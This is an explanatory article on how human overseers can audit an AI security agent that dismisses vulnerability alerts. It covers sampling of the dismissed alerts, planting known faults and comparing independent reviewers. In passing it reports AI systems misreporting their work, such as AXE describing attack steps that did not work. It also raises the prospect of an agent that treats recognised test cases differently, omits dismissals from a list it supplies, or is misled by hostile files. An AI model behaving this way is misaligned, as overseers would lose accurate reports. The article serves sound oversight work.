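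**The faulty code never runs.** Shi and colleagues require the analyst to identify the vulnerable functions from the advisory or its fix, then check that nothing in the project's own code leads to them, including through reflection. DevGuard considers this the reason that users can prove most rigorously, because analyzing the compiled program can show whether a call exists. That is too optimistic for programs, such as asciinema, that choose which functions to call while running. This reason is also DevGuard's default, so a reviewer should ask whether the author actually selected it.

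CISA warns that an attacker may divert execution, so the reviewer should look for ways to start the code other than the program's normal route. One of CISA's examples is an unpatched program file that a supplier keeps in case it has to undo an update. The "not affected" claim stops being true if someone goes back to the old file.

**An attacker cannot control the code.** Suitable evidence would show that the program passes only fixed values to the faulty function, or calls it only during installation. CISA accepts this reason only if an attacker could not exploit the flaw without first exploiting at least one other vulnerability. DevGuard calls it the hardest reason to defend, because it depends on every route outside data can take into the product. DevGuard advises anyone making this claim to state which inputs they trust and to revisit the decision when those inputs change.

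**A built-in protection stops the attack.** The author should name the protection and show where it operates. CISA requires a protection that neither attackers nor users can switch off and that completely prevents exploitation by known methods. DevGuard is less strict and accepts a web firewall rule or a network policy, which an administrator can often change. Two statements with the same justification may therefore offer very different assurance, so the reviewer should find out who can switch the protection off.

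An agent's reason may not fit any of the five justifications. In one VEX-Bench case, the data-pipeline program Apache Airflow is not affected by CVE-2023-47248 because a setting disables the vulnerable feature by default. To check this, a reviewer has to find the setting, confirm its default value and confirm that no other code overrides it while the program runs. CISA's list, unlike CycloneDX's, has no justification for this situation, and `inline_mitigations_already_exist` would be wrong if users can change the setting. It is safer to use the free-text explanation and name the setting there, so readers know not to change it.

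### Two claims and their evidence

Another VEX-Bench case concerns Nacos, Alibaba's system for configuring and locating services. Shi and colleagues label it not affected by CVE-2025-55752 because the vulnerable code is unreachable. Their evidence is that Nacos includes the affected library, but Nacos's own source code never refers to the functions that the security patch changed. They name the commit they examined, 20caf99, so a reviewer can inspect the same code.

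A reviewer could repeat that work by confirming the installed version, reading the patch for the names of the changed functions and searching Nacos for them. The label is probably right, but this search is not enough to establish it, because the flaw is in Apache Tomcat, a web server that runs much of its own code whenever a request arrives, even if the application never mentions that code. The flaw involves URL rewriting, which Tomcat performs only if someone has set up rules for it, so the reviewer should also check how Nacos sets up Tomcat.

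The second claim, which may be only an illustration, appears in the documentation of 5-Spot, a project hosted by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. The claim uses the justification `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` for a flaw in libxml2, a library that reads XML files. Its explanation is that 5-Spot does not parse untrusted XML and never runs the affected code.

The first half of that explanation does not support the second, because a program that parses only trusted XML may still run the faulty code. If 5-Spot does this, the claim could still be true, but the correct justification is that an attacker cannot control the code, and the reviewer has to check where the XML comes from. If 5-Spot parses no XML at all, the original justification may be right, and the reviewer has to check that no other part of the program uses libxml2.

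### When the analysis is right but the claim fails

An agent may correctly show that a program never calls a certain function, but the flaw may be in a different one. Shi and colleagues describe finding the exact vulnerable functions as a challenge in itself, citing a 2024 paper by Dunlap and colleagues on matching advisories to such functions. Shi's annotators therefore read both the advisory and, when one was available, the original patch. Even a patch may not show every function that matters, because developers may repair a flaw in one function although a program can reach that flaw through several others.

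An advisory can also name the wrong product, which causes a false alarm. VEX-Bench's instructions include a verdict for this kind of error, which the agent may use only with concrete evidence of a mismatch. If the advisory leaves out an affected product, the scanner may raise no alert, and the overseer will have no claim to review.

Other claims are correct at first but become wrong later, for example when an operator changes a setting or a new release adds a call to the vulnerable function. A reviewer has to know when someone last examined the claim, and the document's date may not show this. When 5-Spot publishes a release, an automated process replaces the document's author and date with those of the release but leaves the individual statements unchanged. The libxml2 statement is dated 19 April 2026, but a December release would give the document a December date even if nobody had looked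 at the claim since April. The process rejects badly formatted files but does not check whether the statements are true.

Rules that automatically clear alerts create a similar risk. A DevGuard user can turn one decision into a rule that applies to every matching finding, including those from later scans. DevGuard also recommends rules that enough other organisations have written, and a user can adopt one with a single click. It weights these recommendations by a trust score so that one account can't create a false consensus. But even if a hundred organisations are right that their products never call a function, the next organisation's product may call it. Before accepting such a rule, the reviewer should check that its reason depends only on the shared library and not on how each product uses it.

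### Trying to trigger the flaw

A successful attack on a faithful test copy refutes a "not affected" claim, whatever reason the author gave. Some AI systems now attempt such attacks automatically. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes one that creates a test environment for each suspected flaw, tries the attack in an isolated container and then discards the environment. Its tests on OpenSSL, WordPress and other projects suggest that this greatly reduces false alarms. However, a failed attack does not show that a system is safe, because the attacker may have made a mistake.

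In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing their system on 40 critical vulnerabilities in real web applications. The system received the source code, a running copy of the application, the general type of weakness and its suspected location, but not the advisory or the patch. Automated checks then tested for signs of success, such as changed database records.

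| System | Confirmed in one run | Confirmed within five runs |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 25% | 30% |
| A single agent with the same information | 15% | 17.5% |
| AXE without the source code or report details | 7.5% | 10% |

AXE confirmed 12 of the 40 vulnerabilities. A reviewer who treated each failure as proof of safety would have wrongly cleared the other 28. The test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably confirm many more.

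A failed attempt is strong evidence only if the system almost always succeeds on real cases. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, and the system confirms 30% of real cases and never confirms a harmless one. After a failure, the chance that the alert is real is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%.

A team that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm needs this chance to be below 1%. If the chance starts at 10%, the system would have to confirm about 91% of real cases to lower it that far.

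Five failed attempts by the same system are not much stronger evidence than one. If every run had an independent 25% chance of success on each vulnerability, five runs would have confirmed 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, of the vulnerabilities. AXE confirmed only 30%, so when it failed on a vulnerability in the first run, it usually failed in the later runs too.

Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of the 28 failures, leaving out three that did not suit their set-up. Some failures had more than one cause. In 15, AXE misunderstood the vulnerability. In 11, it targeted the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it missed a precondition, such as logging in with the right role or changing a setting first. A more capable attacker might avoid all of these mistakes.

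Some of the 15 misunderstandings resemble the errors behind wrong "not affected" verdicts. In three cases AXE assumed a defence that did not exist, and in two it declared the flaw unexploitable before exploring the application properly. In four, it followed a misleading weakness category or description. Sajadi and colleagues recommend keeping unconfirmed reports open for human review. A failed attempt would be stronger evidence if the same attempt had already worked on a copy known to be vulnerable, because the reviewer could then rule out many of these mistakes.

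Successful attempts need checking too. For 11 of AXE's 12 successes, the researchers could repeat the result by following AXE's instructions. In the twelfth, the attack had worked, but AXE's report described different steps, which did not work. A reviewer should therefore rerun the demonstration, or at least read the recorded commands, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

When the claim depends on a patch, a blocked attack is also incomplete evidence. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) guide, cites a review in which 86% of AI-written patches stopped the attack that the testers supplied. Wheeler warns that this figure is far too generous, because a patch can block one attack without fully repairing the flaw. In a separate test that checked whether the patch removed the flaw itself and left the program working, AI systems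 succeeded about half the time. The two tests used different vulnerabilities, so comparing their results gives only a rough idea of how often a patch that blocks an attack is an incomplete repair.

### Current advice on human review

OpenSSF (2026) advises developers to use one step to find possible vulnerabilities and a separate step to confirm them. It warns that an agent doing both together often finds reasons to dismiss real ones. The advice concerns searching for new flaws, but the same risk arises when one agent investigates an alert and also decides whether to close it. Adding a separate reviewer does not fully solve the problem, since the reviewers that looked for bugs in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were less overconfident but not reliably better at spotting failures.

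OpenSSF also recommends running AI tools repeatedly, with several approaches, until they stop finding anything useful. AXE's results suggest that the variety of approaches matters more than the number of runs. To check a "not affected" claim, a reviewer could combine a search of the source code, a recorded run of the program and an attempt to trigger the flaw, because each can reveal mistakes that the others miss.

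OpenSSF asks for automated tests and human review before developers accept any AI-written patch. The case for human review of a dismissed alert is at least as strong, because users are even less likely to notice a wrong dismissal than a bad patch.

The human reviewer should focus on facts the agent could not see. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, point out that outsiders and AI tools do not know how an organisation has configured its software, what protections it has or what data is nearby. They mainly worry that such tools exaggerate risks, but the same missing information can also lead an agent to clear an affected system. For example, an agent may correctly read the default settings in a repository without knowing that the company changed them two years ago. The person who runs the system can often check for such a change in minutes.

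Aniszczyk and colleagues also recommend that projects publish a threat model, which describes how people should use the software, what could go wrong and which configurations they must avoid. A reviewer can compare an agent's claim with this document. If the agent dismisses a flaw because it needs a forbidden configuration, the reviewer can check whether the threat model forbids that configuration and whether the actual system uses it.

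Good records make the review faster. GitHub's security researchers built an AI system that sorts static-analysis alerts. They have it write a report with its details and conclusions, rather than create attacks, so that people can verify the result quickly. A useful record for a "not affected" claim would likewise include the version examined, the functions the agent searched for, the calls it followed and the settings it assumed. Without that record, the reviewer has to repeat most of the investigation, which would take about 50 hours for 100 dismissals at the VEX-Bench annotators' pace.

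## How can an overseer estimate how many dismissed alerts were real?

An overseer can draw a random sample of the alerts that an agent dismissed and have someone investigate them again. Even if the reviewer finds no mistakes in a sample of 300 from 10,000 dismissed alerts, up to about 100 real vulnerabilities could remain among them. Software engineers have also estimated how many faults were missed by planting known faults and by comparing the findings of independent reviewers, but both of these methods can badly underestimate the number.

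### Why checking the kept alerts is not enough

In the invented queue of 100 alerts, the agent reported 32 systems as affected, and 24 of them were. An analyst who investigated all 32 would learn that three-quarters of the agent's warnings were right, but would see the same 32 cases whether the agent had dismissed no real vulnerabilities, six or 40. Recall and the false omission rate both depend on how many of the dismissed alerts were real, and nobody has investigated those alerts.

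### Sampling the dismissed pile

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of emails for evidence they must give the other side. They set most of the documents aside, then run an elusion test, which means reviewing a random sample of the discards. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which is the same as the false omission rate.

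The July 2023 court order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (FindLaw) describes one such test in a patent dispute. Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 of the roughly 590,000 documents it had set aside and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The pile later grew to 662,502 documents. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle the dispute, applied the rate to the larger pile and estimated it held about 530 relevant documents. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two finds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

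A new keyword search then found 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. The order was sensible because it covered only 50 documents. But the 28 documents are weak evidence against the test, because a sample of one document in about 250 has roughly a 90% chance of missing all of them. Random sampling can estimate how many relevant documents remain, but a targeted search is better for finding them. A security team that discovers one wrong dismissal could search for others with the same cause.

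Recall can also be poor when the elusion rate is low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of a review that keeps 100,000 documents and discards 900,000. If 55% of the kept documents and 5% of the discarded ones are relevant, the review has found 55,000 relevant documents and missed 45,000. Its recall is 55%, although 95% of its discards were correct. Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.

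The sample must also cover everything dropped at any stage. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which software chose documents for human reviewers to read. A sample of the documents the software never passed on contained no relevant ones, which implied a recall of 100%. An expert then reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without seeing the earlier decisions, and the measured recall was 64%. The human reviewers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents, which the first sample missed because it included only documents they had never received.

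In April 2025 a US judge refused to allow a similar gap in a case about insulin prices, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Express Scripts wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of its validation sample, but the judge ordered it to sample from the full set. Elastic would likewise have to sample both the reports that HackerOne's check rejects and those that its own agent rejects. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs in the insulin litigation and has argued since 2013 against relying on elusion tests alone, but the Redgrave result supports his argument.

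Lawyers already use sampling to check AI systems that make the final decision. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn let an AI tool decide which documents were relevant and people checked samples of each type of result. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, which estimate the share of rejected documents that were actually relevant. In June 2026 the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. Such a deficiency is hard to identify without seeing the rejected documents, and a customer who relies on a software supplier's "not affected" statements has much the same problem.

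### If the sample contains no mistakes

Suppose a share *p* of the dismissals are wrong. The chance that all *n* dismissals in a random sample are right is then about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

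*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read that an operation had caused no complications. They said it works for samples of more than 30.

If reviewers find no real alerts in a sample of 300 dismissals, the bound on the share that were real is 3/300, or 1%. For an agent that dismissed 10,000 alerts, that is 100 real ones. The table shows how easily a sample of 300 can miss the real cases among 10,000 dismissals.

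| Real cases among 10,000 dismissals | Chance that a sample of 300 contains none |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2% |

A clean sample therefore makes 200 real cases very unlikely but is quite compatible with 30. It does not make 100 likely, and the true number may be zero.

The rule applies only if every dismissal had the same chance of being selected. If a team picks the 300 most recent dismissals, or those with the shortest explanations, the result is weak evidence about the rest.

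### Why rare mistakes need large samples

To lower the bound from 1% to 0.1%, the team needs a clean sample of 3,000 dismissals instead of 300. The VEX-Bench annotators took about 30 minutes per case, and at that pace the smaller sample takes 150 hours and the larger one 1,500. The total number of dismissals has little effect on the sample size needed. A team with 100,000 dismissals also needs about 300 clean cases for a 1% bound, but that bound allows up to 1,000 real alerts among them.

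A good agent may still fail a test that allows no mistakes. By the earlier estimate, about 0.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's "not affected" verdicts would be wrong in a queue where 5% of alerts are real. That rate is acceptable to a team that tolerates 1%, but a sample of 300 verdicts would contain no mistakes only about 12% of the time. A single mistake in the sample raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, which is above the team's limit. Dimm makes the same objection to such tests in law in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, because they often reject reviews with adequate recall.

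Estimating recall takes even more work, because the sample has to contain enough real cases. Dimm says the usual sample size is about 400 divided by the share of documents that are relevant. If 5% of alerts were real, an overseer would have to review about 8,000 of them, and if 1% were real, about 40,000.

Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a smaller sample. About 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a team checks 1,500 of the 491,500 it discarded. Ten of those 1,500 are relevant, or 0.67%. The best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 83%, so the team still can't tell whether it found most of the relevant documents.

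Teams can also mislead themselves by repeating a test until they pass. Lewis and colleagues prove that if reviewers check their estimate after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target, their true recall falls short of the target on average. Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. If 1% of dismissals are wrong, one sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no wrong dismissals, but a team that draws ten separate samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample and would be wrong to report only that one.

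An overall rate can hide a type of flaw that the agent handles badly. In Xiong and Zhang's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 handled weak hashing badly. If only a few of the 300 sampled alerts involved weak hashing, the team could overlook the problem. Ahmadia and colleagues describe the standard remedy of sampling each type separately, but a 1% bound for each type then requires about 300 clean cases of that type.

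### The reviewer's own mistakes

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognises every real case in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes about 3 / (*n* × *s*). For example, if a reviewer finds no real cases in a sample of 300 from 10,000 dismissals, the upper bound is about 125 real cases among the 10,000 if the reviewer recognises 80% of them, and about 200 if the reviewer recognises half.

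Ahmadia and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the Redgrave study, which used 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids. A 24-person team working with older software found 64% of the relevant documents, and a generative AI tool found 88%. The 64% and 88% figures depend on an expert's judgement of what was relevant, and the expert may also have made mistakes.

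The share *s* has to describe the cases that the agent missed. These are probably harder than average, like the Android driver bug that human reviewers also overlooked. A reviewer who catches 80% of real vulnerabilities in general may catch far fewer of those that an agent has missed.

Reviewers may also lean towards the original verdict if they know it. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding it at first, then revealing it so reviewers can reconsider any disagreements, and recording every change. For a security alert, this also means hiding the agent's explanation, since a reviewer who finds it convincing can stop looking too soon. Mixing in some alerts that the agent kept would prevent reviewers from guessing that it had dismissed every case.

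A reviewer can also mistake harmless cases for real ones, which matters when real cases are rare. A reviewer who does this for 1% of harmless cases would report about three in a sample of 300, which could make an excellent agent look as if 1% of its dismissals were wrong. This mistake is easier to fix than missing a real case, because the team can investigate those three cases more thoroughly. Finding missed cases would mean rechecking every case the reviewer cleared, which would double the work.

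### Planting known faults

Another way to measure misses is to hide known faults among the unknown ones and count how many the tester finds. Gerald Weinberg described this for programmers in 1970, borrowing the idea from an air-defence system that used false signals to keep radar operators alert. Robert Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives the basic measure. If an overseer plants *S* faults and the tester finds *s* of them, the tester's estimated recall is

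*s* / *S*.

If the tester also finds *r* real faults, the estimated total of real faults is *r* divided by that recall, or *r* × *S* / *s*.

*Estimating the Number of Defects in Source Code* (2022) gives an example with 15 planted faults. Testers find 35 faults, of which six are planted and 29 are real, so they have found 40% of the planted faults. If they have also found 40% of the real ones, the program started with about 73 real faults and still has about 44.

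For an agent that sorts alerts, the planted cases would be systems known to be affected. Planting cases works well for rare errors, because the overseer can include as many real cases as the test needs instead of hoping a random sample contains some. It also avoids most of the reviewer's mistakes, since the overseer already knows the answers. But an agent that called every system affected would catch every planted case, so the result means little unless the overseer also counts false alarms.

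The assumption that most often fails is that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) explains that a program that inserts bugs automatically may give variables odd names or move data in ways that don't fit the surrounding code. A tester may use these oddities to find the planted bugs easily while still missing real ones. Copying real vulnerabilities avoids this problem, but an AI agent may remember a published case from its training.

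The estimate also depends on which kinds of flaws the overseer plants. An overseer who planted only SQL injection flaws would have estimated Claude Sonnet 4's recall at about 99% and learned nothing about the weak-hashing flaws it usually dismissed. An overseer may also think of planting only the faults that the agent's developers already tried to prevent.

Outside security, researchers have tested AI reviewers by planting errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which five AI evaluators were given 2,400 deliberately altered answers and, on average, missed the drop in quality more than half the time. In security benchmarks such as VEX-Bench, researchers also know which cases are real, but these benchmarks measure performance on a separate test rather than on a company's own queue. It is unclear how many security teams plant known cases among an agent's alerts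 or regularly sample its dismissals.

### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching more. If half the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that researchers began applying this idea to software inspections in 1992. The faults that the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked fish.

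If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ real faults, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose two people separately recheck the same set of dismissed alerts. The first finds 12 real cases and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's cases, so the 10 are probably about half of all the real ones, for an estimated total of 20 (12 × 10 / 6). Together, the reviewers found 16 different cases, so about 4 remain unfound.

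The formula requires that a case found by one reviewer be no more likely to have been found by the other than a case the first one missed, though the reviewers need not be equally good. This condition usually fails because some faults are easier to find than others. Cook points out in a blog post that the method assumes all bugs are equally hard for a given tester to find. If both reviewers find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate comes out too low.

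Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. They proposed a correction based on past experience, which improved the estimates. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. If four people each rechecked the same 300 dismissals at 30 minutes per dismissal, the work would take 600 person-hours.

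### When the reviewers are AI models

AI reviewers would make this much cheaper, but two of them may miss the same cases. Suppose the dismissed alerts include 100 real vulnerabilities and each of two models finds 80. The table compares a pair of models whose misses are unrelated with a pair that shares half of its misses.

| | Unrelated misses | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 64 | 70 |
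| Found by at least one | 96 | 90 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 91 |
| Estimated still missing | 4 | 1 |
| Actually missing | 4 | 10 |

When the models miss the same cases, they leave more real cases undiscovered, but the formula gives a lower estimate of how many remain. An overseer could not tell from the two lists which column applied.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Replacing two weak reviewers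 with two strong ones may therefore leave their remaining mistakes more alike.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models chose when both had failed. Two models that wrongly clear an affected system automatically give the same answer, so the percentages don't directly show how many vulnerabilities both would miss. To judge a "not affected" verdict, an overseer needs to know how often models fail on the same case.

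*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) comes closer to an answer, although it tested models that write code rather than review it. Twelve models solved 224 problems in five programming languages, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Groups of different models did better than repeated runs of one model, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

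Evidence from code review is more limited. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Some shared failures would occur by chance, but a team using all five models would still have received no warning about those 19.

Voting can do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the questions were multiple-choice, so one of 15 models will often be right by luck.

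Disagreement between models is still useful because it gives a person a reason to check a particular dismissal. Agreement is much weaker evidence. The coding models, for example, agreed that some repairs would succeed, and those repairs failed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If an AI model reviews the sample of dismissals, its verdicts therefore need checking against cases that people have independently settled.

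### If the agent is misled or misreports

An agent may be misled by what it reads or misreport what it did. Random sampling still works in both cases if someone else draws the sample from the scanner's original list of alerts and the reviewer investigates the system without relying on the agent's account. If the agent supplied the list, it could leave out some of its dismissals.

Planted cases are less dependable when misleading material may have influenced the agent. They can test for this influence only if they contain similar material, and an agent that recognises them as tests may treat them more carefully than real alerts. Comparing AI reviewers is even less dependable, because the same misleading file could cause all of them to wrongly clear the same system. Their agreement would then lower the estimate of how many real cases were missed.
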